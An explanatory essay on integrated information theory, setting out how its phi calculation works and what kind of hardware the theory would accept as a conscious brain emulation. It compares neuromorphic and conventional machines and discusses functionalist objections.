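# Hardware that integrated information theory would accept as a conscious brain emulation

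## Integrated information theory and the hardware question

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators have developed since 2004. According to IIT, whether a system is conscious, and what its experience is like, depends on how its physical parts act on one another, so two systems that perform the same computation can differ in whether they are conscious. Computational functionalism, the more common assumption in artificial intelligence, holds that performing the right computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever hardware performs it.

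The two views conflict over brain emulation. A brain emulation reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Suppose engineers ran one on two machines. The processor machine is a rack of ordinary computer chips that store the state of every simulated neuron as numbers in memory and update those numbers in turn. The neuron machine is a physical network, with a dedicated circuit for each neuron and a physical link for each connection between neurons. Both machines go through the same simulated spikes in the same order. When asked, both would describe the same childhood and say they were awake.

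A functionalist has no reason to distinguish the processor machine from the neuron machine, but a defender of IIT does, because they are different physical objects. In the processor machine, transistors, memory cells and clock lines affect one another in a pattern that looks nothing like a brain's. In the neuron machine, the influences among the circuits can at least follow those among the neurons.

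The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a prominent defender of IIT, compares causal power to the gravity of a black hole. In Scientific American's *What Does It ‘Feel’ Like to Be a Chatbot?*, he wrote that an astrophysicist can simulate a black hole on a laptop without anyone being sucked in, because the simulation does not produce the black hole's gravity. He thinks engineers likewise have to build causal power into a machine, and that software cannot supply it. He therefore allows that a neuromorphic computer, one organised like the nervous system, could be as conscious as a human, but he denies that a computer of standard design could be.

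The comparison with a simulated black hole, which has no gravity, assumes that consciousness is like gravity. A functionalist will reply that it is more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform. IIT also offers a calculation, which Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied to a toy computer of 117 units in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They found that the computer could match another system's behaviour exactly without sharing its causal structure.

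Researchers disagree bitterly about whether IIT is right. The first direct test of IIT against a leading rival, global neuronal workspace theory (on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely), appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) had both camps agree on pass and fail criteria in advance, then recorded brain activity in 256 people. As *Beyond Cortical Signatures* recounts, neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed; the experiment did not find the sustained synchronisation within the posterior cortex that IIT predicted. More than 100 academics had already called the theory pseudoscience in a letter of September 2023. The dispute continued in 2025 in *Nature Neuroscience*, where IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz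 and colleagues (2025) set out the case against IIT in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact", according to The New York Times (2025), while *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) assessed the charge and drew lessons from the dispute. The critics also objected that the *Nature* experiment did not test IIT's fundamental claims. They seem right on this point, since synchrony in the human cortex is poor evidence either way about silicon. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since planned further tests in monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The hardware question is therefore conditional: if IIT is right, what would a machine have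 to be like for the emulation to be conscious?

### From experience to physical requirements

IIT starts from experience and works outward to physics. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which presents the current version of the theory, begins with the fact that experience exists and then lists five properties, called axioms, that are meant to be true of every conceivable experience. To test a candidate axiom, one tries to conceive of an experience without the property. Space, the flow of time and a sense of self fail this test, since one can conceive of experiences that lack them. Unity passes, and *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) gives the example of a flash and a bang. Anyone who experiences both together experiences a "flashbang", which is again one whole.

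Each axiom has a counterpart, a postulate, that states what the physical basis of the experience must be like.

| Property | Axiom: every experience | Postulate: the physical system must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is this specific one | be in a specific state that picks out a specific cause and effect |
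| Integration | is one whole | do this as a whole, so that any division into parts loses something |
| Exclusion | has a definite border | consist of a definite set of units, no more and no fewer |
| Composition | has a structure | have subsets of units with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Behind all five postulates stands an assumption about what it is to exist physically. In IIT, to exist is to have cause-effect power, the capacity of a system to make a difference to its own past and future states. (A difference to the past sounds odd. It means that the present state makes some past states more likely than others to have come before it.)

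The step from IIT's axioms to its postulates is the easiest one to reject. Albantakis and colleagues call it an "inference to a good explanation", which is weaker than a proof. Someone could grant that every experience is one whole and still think that a unified computation explains its wholeness. IIT requires the wholeness to be in the hardware, and nearly all its verdicts on machines depend on that choice.

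### How the calculation works

The calculation starts with units, which are components that have at least two states and can both affect and be affected by other components. A neuron qualifies, and a transistor may too. The theory has its own rule for the grain, the size in space and time at which units are defined, so the analyst cannot choose whichever level of description is convenient. The rule also determines when several small units count as one macro unit.

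The next element is the transition probability matrix (TPM), a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state an experimenter could put the system in. For a system of n two-state units, the table has 2ⁿ rows, one for each possible state. The experimenter fills it in by setting the units and seeing what follows. Watching the system run is not enough, because rows for states that never occur in normal running count as much as the others. This leads to the odd prediction, spelled out by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, that silent neurons still contribute to consciousness as long as they could fire, but disabled neurons do not.

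The transition probability matrix (TPM) does not specify what the units are made of. Albantakis and colleagues leave no further role for intrinsic physical properties or laws of nature, so being made of silicon does not in itself count against an emulation. But the TPM must describe the machine's physical components, and even a perfectly accurate TPM of the simulated neurons does not do that.

The analyst then picks a candidate set of units and treats everything outside it as background. In *Glossary of IIT Terms*, Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024) name the supply of oxygenated blood as a likely background condition for the brain. A machine's power supply would presumably be one too. The analyst removes the background's contribution mathematically, leaving only the candidate's causal power over itself.

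Suppose the candidate is in state s. To find the next state that s favours most, Albantakis and colleagues score every possible next state by multiplying two numbers. The first is the probability that s leads to it. The second is the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to chance, where chance is the average probability over all the states the system could have started from. The next state with the highest score is the effect state, e. A similar calculation in reverse, using Bayes' rule, finds the cause state, which is the past state that s points back to most strongly. Because the two numbers are multiplied, adding units can raise the score by allowing a larger departure from chance, or lower it by spreading the probability over more states.

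So far nothing makes the candidate a single thing. For that the analyst cuts it into parts, replaces every influence across the cut with random noise, and checks how much less likely the effect state has become. The loss is the integrated effect information:

φ_e = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) ]

Here p(e | s) is the probability that the intact system goes from its present state s to the effect state e, and p_cut(e | s) is the same probability after the cut. If the cut makes no difference, the ratio is 1, so its logarithm and the loss are both 0. If the cut halves the probability, the logarithm is 1. The p(e | s) in front scales the loss by how reliably the intact system reaches e, so a system whose probability is spread over many next states scores low. If the cut makes e more likely, the loss counts as zero. The result is measured in ibits, which are bits weighted by a probability.

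IIT also calculates a matching quantity for the cause state and uses the smaller of the two. A system can be cut in many ways, and IIT uses the least damaging cut, on the reasoning that a system is only as unified as its most weakly joined parts. Cutting a system in half can sever more connections than cutting off one unit, so the analyst compares cuts by dividing each loss by the number of connections the cut could sever. The system integrated information, φ_s, is the absolute loss, before this division, at the cut with the lowest relative loss.

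Weak links between parts of a system can greatly reduce its integrated information (φ_s). *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) compares three networks of four noisy units. In an evenly connected network, φ_s was 48.1% of the system's total power to specify its own states. The share fell to 21.2% in a network of two tight pairs with weak links between them, and to 10.0% where three tight units had only weak links to a fourth. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet consciousness does not seem to depend on it. Defenders of IIT likewise attribute this to its modular, mostly one-way circuits.

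Many overlapping sets of units can have a φ_s above zero at once, but the exclusion postulate allows only one of them to be a complex, which is a set with higher φ_s than any set that overlaps it. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair of units has a φ_s of 0.17 ibits, all three units together have 0.13, and one unit alone has 0.04. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit is left as background even though the φ_s of the full trio is also positive. According to IIT, only a complex is conscious, so a component can be active, well connected and essential to the machine's behaviour and still not be part of any conscious system.

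The last step is to unfold the complex by checking every subset of its units for a cause and an effect within the complex that the subset specifies irreducibly. Each subset that has both gives a distinction. Where the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states, there is a relation. The full set of distinctions and relations is the cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with what the experience is like. The integrated information of all the distinctions and relations adds up to Φ (big phi), the quantity of consciousness. Φ is different from φ_s, which determines which set of units is conscious.

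### A loop of two units, and a one-way pair

Two units, A and B, are enough to show integration appearing and disappearing. Each is either ON or OFF, and they are connected in a loop, so that at every update each copies the other's previous state. Each copies correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The TPM is as follows.

| Present state | Next: both OFF | Next: only A ON | Next: only B ON | Next: both ON |
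|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both OFF | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Only A ON | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Only B ON | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Both ON | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

If both units are ON now, the effect state is both ON again, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with an average of 0.25 down the last column. If the link from B to A is cut, A receives noise and is ON half the time. The probability of both ON then drops to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the loss is 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.45), or about 0.69 ibits. Cutting the link from A to B instead gives the same loss. Cutting both links lowers the probability to 0.25, for a loss of 1.37 ibits.

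Per link, all three cuts are equally damaging. For such ties the 2023 rules take the largest absolute loss, and the cause side gives identical numbers, so φ_s is 1.37 ibits. Neither unit alone has any power over itself, since neither has a link back to itself. The pair is therefore a complex. (A revision of φ_s that Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, put forward would lower the figure to 0.30, and to zero if the copying were perfect.)

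If the influence runs only from A to B, B still copies A with probability 0.9, but A turns ON or OFF with equal probability whatever B does. When both units are ON, the probability that both are ON next is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, well above the chance level of 0.25, so the present state does affect the next one. But B has no influence on A, so cutting the connection from B to A leaves the probability at 0.45. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, its logarithm is 0, and φ_s is 0. Neither unit qualifies as a complex alone either, so the one-way pair contains no complex.

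The result depends on cutting one direction at a time. Cutting both directions at once would yield 0.38 ibits for the one-way pair and make it look integrated. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall and colleagues justify the one-way cuts by arguing that a part that only receives input has no role in specifying the state of the rest, and so is not really a part. In a system of any size, φ_s is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or indirectly.

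The difference between the loop and the one-way pair is hard to see from outside. B follows A 90% of the time in both, so someone who tested only that could not tell them apart. An emulation raises the same difficulty with billions of units instead of two.

### Conscious at all, or conscious as the person was

For a machine that runs a brain emulation, the hardware question is whether the machine contains a large complex with high φ_s, and whether the cause-effect structure of that complex resembles that of the emulated brain.

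Even a loop of two units can form a complex. Tononi and Boly expect a brain to contain many tiny complexes besides the main one. They call the tiny ones "ontological dust" and do not think they are conscious in any meaningful way. The useful test for an emulation is therefore whether a single complex includes the components that do the emulating, or whether the machine divides into many tiny complexes.

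A substantial φ_s does not guarantee a rich experience. Albantakis and colleagues analysed several networks of six units, all in the same state. Six units in a one-way ring form a complex with a φ_s of 1.74 ibits, but its structure has distinctions only for single units, and few relations. Six units in a lattice, each with its own pattern of connections, also form a complex, with 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits. After a slight change to the lattice, four of its units had a higher φ_s than the whole and became the complex instead.

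Marshall and colleagues propose analysing a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates another system. They list three possible outcomes: the computer might have no meaningful cause-effect structure, a rich structure that matches the simulated system, or a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates. The third would be the strangest result for an emulation. According to integrated information theory, the machine would have an experience, perhaps a vivid one, but its speech would describe somebody else's. For a person who hoped to survive as an emulation, this would be no better than a machine with no experience at all, and asking the machine would not reveal the mismatch.

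*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met the postulates and its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. How similar the two structures must be is unclear, because Marshall and colleagues have yet to develop a measure of distance between cause-effect structures that doesn't depend on how an analyst labels the units. Without such a measure, the cautious reading is strict, because if the experience is the structure, any change in the structure changes the experience in some way. The obvious way for engineers to get the structure right is to build components that affect one another as the neurons do.

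## Copying the brain's causal structure in hardware

The neuron machine comes closer than any other brain emulation to meeting IIT's requirements for consciousness. Its engineers would first have to identify the relevant units of the brain. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, expect these to be single neurons or small local groups of neurons, acting over about a tenth of a second. The engineers would then build one physical component for each unit and connect the components so that each responds to the others with the same probabilities as the original. If they succeeded, the machine would have the same transition probability matrix (TPM) as the brain. According to IIT, it would then have the same experience as the brain whenever it was in the same state.

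### Why an equal TPM is enough

This is because the calculation takes only the TPM and the present state as inputs, whatever the units are made of. Two systems with the same TPM and state therefore have the same φ_s for every candidate set of units. They then have the same complex, which unfolds into the same cause-effect structure. The noisy two-unit loop has a φ_s of 1.37 ibits whether its units are neurons or transistor circuits, provided that each circuit counts as a single unit.

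The match has to hold unit by unit, and a machine can fail this test even if it tracks the brain's overall state perfectly. Suppose the loop's two units, A and B, copy each other without error, so they swap states at every update. In a second machine, unit X stores the state of A, and unit Y is ON when A and B differ, so X and Y together determine the states of A and B. Swapping A and B never changes whether they differ, so Y only has to hold its own state, while X has to flip whenever Y is ON. Y therefore influences X, but X doesn't influence Y, and φ_s for the pair is zero. The original loop scores 2 ibits under the 2023 rules, though zero under the 2025 revision.

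Like the smaller coded pair, the processor machine can hold all the information about the simulated neurons without reproducing how they influence one another.

### What a wiring diagram or a recording leaves out

A connectome, a map of every neuron and every connection in a brain, does not determine the TPM. An AND gate and an OR gate can have identical wiring, with two inputs and one output, yet they respond differently when exactly one input is ON. To copy a brain's TPM, engineers would also need the strength of every synapse and the rule by which each neuron turns its inputs into spikes.

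A recording of the brain's activity leaves out even more, because a brain never enters most of its possible states. A network of only 50 two-state units has 2⁵⁰ possible states, about 1.1 quadrillion. If it updated every millisecond for 80 years, it would pass through at most 2.5 trillion of them, or about one in 450. The TPM also includes rows for the states the network never enters, but engineers don't have to measure each row separately. If each neuron's next state depends only on its direct inputs, they can reproduce the full table by copying each neuron's response rule, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives.

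Kanai and Ma (2026) defend a form of functionalism in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, but they also hold that neither a connectome stored in a file nor a film of brain activity is enough for consciousness. The file does nothing, and the film shows one fixed sequence of states that would stay the same if someone altered one of the neurons it shows.

A silent neuron counts toward the cause-effect structure as long as it could fire. Tononi and Koch compare such neurons to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. When someone sees an actress's face in a film, a silent neuron elsewhere in the visual cortex makes certain past and future states less likely, such as those involved in seeing a book. A drug that disabled the neuron would end this contribution. An emulator that shut down idle circuits to save power might do the same, unless an incoming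 signal could still reactivate each circuit in time. Deleting the neurons that never fired during testing would be riskier still, because the machine would pass the same tests again even though its cause-effect structure had changed.

### What IIT's authors have said about silicon brains

Tononi and Koch are more confident about ordinary computers in the abstract of their 2015 paper than in its argument. In the abstract, they write that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". Their argument, like Koch's about the black hole, is that the simulated brain is virtual, so only the computer's physical parts can have causal power. They "suspect" that these parts would "likely" break down into many tiny complexes, because each component of a digital circuit has so few direct connections to others. Findlay and colleagues' later analysis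 of a toy computer gives this suspicion some support.

Tononi and Koch's most direct statement on neuromorphic hardware is in an endnote to the preprint of *Consciousness* (2014). They see no reason why a neuromorphic model of the brain, built in hardware rather than run as software, "could not approximate, one day, our level of consciousness". This is a cautious claim. It doesn't predict success, and it concerns only the level of consciousness, which is a quantity, so a machine could reach our level with experiences unlike any human's. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) reported their view less cautiously, as the claim that a neuromorphic device with brain-like connectivity and dynamics would be conscious.

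In their 2015 paper, Tononi and Koch also propose connecting a small neuromorphic circuit to a person's brain to test whether the person's experience changes when, and only when, the circuit becomes part of the main complex. The experiment makes sense only if silicon and neurons can belong to the same complex.

Larissa Albantakis and Tononi went further in *What we are is more than what we do*, stating that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be conscious as we are. They argue that biology can't be an additional requirement because the causal structure already accounts for every feature of the experience. Anyone who accepts IIT has to accept this conclusion, but it leaves open whether engineers can build such a brain. Koch's later remarks in *Scientific American* make a stronger claim than the 2014 endnote. None of these statements is based on a calculation for an actual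 chip.

### Which parts of the brain need copying

Most of the brain's neurons may not need copying if the aim is to reproduce the person's experience. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, so an emulation without the cerebellum would need to copy at most about 17 billion, a fifth of the total. Tononi and Koch report that people who lose most of their cerebellum to a stroke walk unsteadily and slur their speech but do not complain of any loss of consciousness. They also exclude from the main complex the retina, the motor neurons of the spinal cord, and circuits that loop out of the cortex and back in. They report simulations in which pathways like these influenced the main complex and responded to it without becoming part of it.

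It is less certain where the main complex lies among those 17 billion. Tononi and Koch leave open whether it is at the front or the back of the cortex, and whether it includes the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The theory requires only that it lie wherever integrated information peaks. Defenders of IIT have since favored the back of the cortex, but the experiment by Ferrante and colleagues did not settle the question. The complex may also grow, shrink or move as the brain's condition changes. Engineers who built dedicated hardware for the back of the cortex alone would risk leaving out part or all of the complex, so the whole cortex plus the thalamus would be a safer choice.

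The rules of IIT suggest that the rest of the brain could run on ordinary computers, although this is an inference and not a published result. The cerebellum, for example, would count as background, so replacing it with a digital version that sent the cortex the same signals at the same times would not change the transition probability matrix of the complex. The person would still need a cerebellum to walk and speak clearly.

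The substitution risks moving the border of the complex, which could happen suddenly. Tononi and Koch write that if the 200 million fibres joining the two hemispheres were gradually weakened, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. In the preprint, they add that a strong enough link between two people's brains would replace both minds with a single new one. An emulation spread over several circuit boards would risk a split wherever the links between boards were weaker than the corresponding links in the brain. Narrow links to a digital cerebellum seem unlikely to cause a merger.

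Besides sending signals, some of the background releases chemicals such as acetylcholine, which change how strongly cortical neurons affect one another. Tononi and Koch show a simulated cortex breaking up into small complexes as its connections weaken in this way. An ordinary computer could control when such a change happens, but the dedicated circuits would need some physical means of carrying it out.

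### Copies that need dopamine

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) gives a stricter account of copying from outside IIT. In this account, a scientific model consists of equations and an interpretation, which specifies the physical properties that the variables stand for and the physical processes that change them. A simulation only needs states that map onto the equations, while a duplicate must also have the properties and processes that the interpretation specifies.

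Brinz illustrates this with a model of a forest fire on a grid, where each square is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. A laptop that runs the model only simulates the fire, since nothing in it burns. If students light candles on a chessboard according to the model's rules, the flames are real, but the fire spreads only because the students light each candle. Matches standing close together duplicate the fire, because heat from one burning match lights the next.

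Brinz uses a 2008 brain model by Izhikevich and Edelman, which has a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses, described by more than two billion coupled equations. These equations are interpreted in terms of ion channels, enzymes and dopamine, so a duplicate needs these too. Brinz arrives at six criteria, but IIT seems to require only some of them.

| Brinz's criterion | What IIT would require (inferred from its rules) |
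|---|---|
| Vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses | One part for each relevant unit; the electrical values do not matter |
| Spiking voltages | States that follow one another with the same probabilities, in any physical form |
| Dynamics based on ion transport | No |
| Synapses that dopamine and enzymes regulate | No, but something must change the connections in the same way |
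| Short-term and long-term plasticity | Whatever affects the next state; long-term change matters only for staying like the person over time |
| Appropriate connections | Yes |

The two lists differ because Brinz uses a scientist's model to determine which details count, while IIT uses its rule for the grain. A different model would give a different list, and Brinz offers this model as an illustration, not as the definitive account of the brain. In IIT, a chemical matters only through its effect on the TPM, so an electronic signal that altered the connections exactly as dopamine does would work just as well.

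Brinz has a weaker standard for duplicating a computation, since computations do not depend on any particular material. To duplicate a neural network, a machine needs a measurable quantity for each neuron's activity and each connection's strength, and these quantities must vary in proportion to the values in the model. The artificial neurons must also act directly on the artificial synapses next to them. An ordinary computer meets neither requirement. It typically stores an activity level as a pattern of 32 charged or discharged capacitors, and the capacitors for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones. A defender of IIT could make the same objection about causal contact, but would have no reason to require proportional quantities. Brinz considers analog chips with memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed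 through them, candidates for duplicating small networks.

### One job for each part

Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, considers the simpler question of whether each part of a machine keeps to one job. "Enbrainment" is the degree to which dedicated hardware carries out the major parts of a mind's algorithm. In a highly enbrained system, a component does the same work from moment to moment, does few other kinds of work, and does it for that system alone. The radio receivers behind the website RANDOM.ORG only help generate random numbers, but they fail the last condition because they serve many unrelated customers. Human brains are fairly enbrained, though some regions contribute to several functions. Ordinary computers are not, because a piece of data may move between memory chips while a program runs, and a processor handles whatever work comes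 next.

A one-to-one copy of the brain would be about as enbrained as the brain itself, but enbrainment and integration don't always occur together. A chip with a dedicated circuit for every stage of a one-way process could be fully enbrained and have a φ_s of zero. Conversely, a large enough square grid of simple logic gates can have a higher Φ than a human brain without running anything like a mind's algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this as an objection to IIT, and by Cerullo's account of their exchange, Tononi accepted that such a grid could be conscious.

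Shiller suggests that requiring enbrainment might help functionalists answer an old objection, but does not argue that consciousness requires it. The philosopher John Searle argued that, under a suitable code, the molecules in a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If every part of an algorithm needs its own physical part, the wall no longer qualifies. A functionalist who accepted this requirement would have a reason to prefer the neuron machine to the processor machine, even if they rejected IIT.

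### The functionalist objection

Most functionalists see no need for dedicated hardware, because they think a faithful simulation of a brain would already be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers popularized a thought experiment in which electronic equivalents gradually replace the neurons in someone's brain while the person's behaviour stays the same. If the final machine is not conscious, consciousness either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed, and both seem hard to believe.

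Defenders of IIT have an easy answer to this version. If each replacement is a physical circuit with the neuron's own transition probabilities and links, the TPM is the same at every stage, and so is the experience. Shanahan and Cerullo therefore changed the experiment. In Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the implants pass signals to and from an external computer, which gradually takes over the neurons and the connections between them. Cerullo's implants communicate by radio with a conventional computer that runs a program without feedback. In both cases, IIT implies that consciousness disappears.

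In Shanahan's thought experiment, Tononi undergoes the procedure without knowing it. Afterwards, "Twin Tononi" still argues for IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his own head. He can doubt the scan, deny his own consciousness or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, because the original Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one fact he is certain of. Shanahan also imagines torturing the twin, wiping the memory and switching the biological brain back on. According to IIT, nobody felt any pain, so a defender of the theory should be willing to go through this for $10,000, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

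*What we are is more than what we do*, by Albantakis and Tononi, gives the general reply that systems with very different causal structures can perform the same function. The twin's protests show only that the function has survived. A sudden change would not be a problem for Tononi and Koch, because they already predict one for the two hemispheres. The $10,000 offer proves little, since anyone less than certain of IIT has good reason to turn it down.

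Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to dismiss. Tononi's brain may have a high Φ, but the Φ plays no part in making him say that he is conscious. His twin says the same thing through a matching chain of causes. IIT starts from judgements about experience, and it is unclear why anyone should trust those judgements if people would make them without having any experience. Tononi could answer that he knows his experience directly and does not infer it from what he says, but the twin would give the same answer.

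Kanai and Ma concede more to IIT. They agree that matching behaviour is not enough, and say a machine's own physical states must respond to interventions as the brain's do. A lookup table fails this test, and so does a feedback network unrolled into a one-way chain, which the "unfolding argument" against IIT relies on. They leave open whether a conventional computer could pass. They disagree with IIT partly because they think the choice of hardware elements as units is made by an outside observer, and they suggest that a unit could be a combination of elements. If one took X as the first unit of the coded pair and the combination "X and Y differ" as the second, the original loop would reappear. A defender of IIT would presumably object that X then belongs to both units, so its causal power counts twice, which Tononi and Koch rule out for overlapping systems.

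The dispute is also about exclusion, which allows a system to be conscious at only one grain. Without it, a computer could contain tiny complexes of transistors and also support a full human experience at the coarser grain of the simulated neurons. Kanai and Ma claim only that the verdict on simulations depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false. Exclusion could also apply to the neuron machine. If the transistors in its circuits formed complexes with a higher φ_s at their finer grain, IIT would count those complexes as conscious instead of the copied brain.

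## Which hardware components count as units

Each artificial neuron in the neuron machine contains many transistors, so the machine copies the brain's causal structure only if each neuron's whole circuit counts as one unit under IIT. If the transistors count separately, the machine's transition probability matrix (TPM) describes far more units than the brain's, and their connections follow the circuit designer's choices instead of the brain's anatomy.

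Which components count as units is also a question for the brain, because a neuron contains synapses, ion channels and molecules. Albantakis and colleagues consider units of any size, from brain regions down to quarks, with updates lasting from minutes to microseconds. The units that count are those with the size and update duration that give the system the highest φ_s. For an emulation to match a brain, the same kind of unit has to give the highest φ_s in both.

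The calculation starts from micro units, the finest parts that an experimenter could set and observe. Each has exactly two states, because telling a third state from the other two would require some inner mechanism, and the unit would then contain finer parts. A macro unit combines one or more micro units, usually several, over one or more updates, and it also has exactly two states. Treating a chip's transistors as its micro units is a simplification, since transistors have parts too.

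### Averages and black boxes

In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) found that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than the fine one it summarises. In their simplified neuron-like systems, integrated information could peak at the coarser level when the fine parts were noisy, or when many different states led to the same next state. They formed macro units by averaging (coarse-graining), so a macro unit's state depended on how many of its parts were ON, not on which ones.

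In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) describe four noisy units in two pairs. Each unit turns ON with a probability of about 0.05, which rises by 0.8 if both members of the other pair are ON. No set of these units has a φ_s above 0.044 ibits. If each pair is grouped into one macro unit that is ON only when both members are, the two macro units together have a φ_s of 1.004 ibits. A single unit turns ON by accident about once in 20 updates, but both members of a resting pair do so together only about once in 400, so the pairs influence each other much more reliably than their members do.

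Averaging the states of a unit's parts works when the parts are alike. In an artificial neuron, one part may store a voltage while another compares it with a threshold, and the average of their states is meaningless. For such cases, *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) defines the macro unit's state as the state of a single output part at a set moment and ignores the other parts. In the paper's example, signals arrive at a neuron's synapses, pass through the cell body and reach the axon hillock, where spikes start. The whole neuron is ON if the hillock fires.

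Their simplest network has three XOR gates, each ON when exactly one of its two inputs was ON. Each gate receives the outputs of the other two through two relays, which delay the signals by one step, so the network has nine parts. A relay has no predictable effect of its own, because the state of the XOR gate depends just as much on the other relay. Under an earlier version of the theory, the nine parts have a Φ of only 0.25. Treating each gate and its two relays as a single black box that updates once every two steps raises Φ to 1.875.

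Another of their examples, closer to a digital chip, has 55 NOR gates, each of which is ON only if all its inputs were OFF. The gates form five groups of 11, and each group takes a majority vote of its three inputs over four steps, much like a crude neuron. Φ is 0.453 for the separate gates, 0.080 when they are grouped into AND and OR units, and 2.333 when they are grouped into the five majority units. Φ is zero for most other groupings. So, at least under the 2018 rules, a neuron-like unit made of ordinary logic gates can have more causal power than the gates.

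### The test for a single unit

The 2018 method tested integration only for the system as a whole, and its cuts between micro units could pass through a macro unit. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues object that this contradicts the idea of a system that exists, for itself, as a collection of macro units. They now also require every macro unit to be "maximally irreducible within". This means that the unit's parts, treated as a system, must have a φ_s that is above zero and higher than that of any other valid system built from those parts alone.

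Only the complex, not each unit, must have a higher φ_s than the larger systems that contain it and the systems that partly overlap it. Once the valid units are known, the analyst compares every system that could be built from them, including systems that mix large and small units. The system with the highest φ_s is the complex.

Without this test, unrelated parts could pass as a unit. In one of the paper's examples, each of four units has a φ_s of 0.024 by itself. If two of them are not linked, their joint φ_s is zero. A very weak link raises it to 0.005, which is still less than either has alone, so the pair is not a valid unit until the link is strong enough.

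Macro units also cannot share parts. A micro unit can't belong to two macro units, carry signals for two, or belong to one while carrying signals for another, because its causal power would then count twice. This rule excludes the overlapping units that Kanai and Ma's functionalism seems to allow.

Under the 2026 test, a one-way group can't be a unit because its φ_s is zero. The XOR boxes of 2018 would fail, since their relays feed the gate and nothing inside the box feeds the relays. The black-box example in *Intrinsic units* has two halves of four units each, and in each half a weak link runs from one unit back to the two that receive the input. With this feedback, each half has a φ_s of 0.030, higher than that of any selection of its parts. Together, the two halves have a φ_s of 1.118 when treated as macro units, compared with 0.135 for the best set of micro units.

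Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, built a simulated agent that catches some falling blocks and avoids others, with 97.7% accuracy. Its network has 72 gates, and each of its artificial neurons consists of 10 to 17 of them. Under the older rules, Φ was higher for the neurons than for the gates. But in the three neurons at the centre of the network, signals run one way from the input gates to the output gate, so under the newer test these circuits would presumably not count as single units, even though they do exactly what a neuron does.

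Living neurons probably fit the criteria for a unit better than the 2018 schematic neuron, in which signals only move forward. When a real neuron fires, the spike also travels back into the dendrites, the branches that receive its input, and affects how they respond to later input.

### Two imperfect AND gates

The smallest system whose φ_s peaks at a macro grain has two micro units, A and B. Each behaves like an AND gate with error rate p, taking its own state and the other's as inputs. The table gives the probabilities for p = 0.05.

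| Present state | A is ON next | B is ON next | Both are ON next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both OFF | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Only A ON | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| Only B ON | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0030 |
| Both ON | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

If both units are OFF, neither has any φ_s alone under the 2023 rules, and the pair has only 0.005 ibits. That is still more than either unit has, so the pair passes the test and may form a macro unit.

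There are 14 ways to assign the pair's four states to two macro states, excluding the two that put all four in the same macro state. The best choice makes the macro unit ON only if A and B are both ON. To set the macro unit to OFF, the analyst gives equal weight to the three micro states that count as OFF. The chance of turning ON is then the average of 0.0025, 0.0030 and 0.0030, or about 0.0028, so the unit stays OFF with probability 0.997. If it is ON, it stays ON with probability 0.9025.

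A single unit has no parts to cut at its own grain, so its φ_s is how strongly it specifies its cause or its effect, whichever is weaker. Here the cause is weaker. Given that the unit is OFF now, the probability that it was OFF before is 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.0975), or 0.911. If it was OFF before, the probability that it is OFF now is 0.997, compared with an average of 0.547 over both earlier states. Its φ_s is therefore 0.911 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547), or 0.788 ibits, more than 150 times the pair's.

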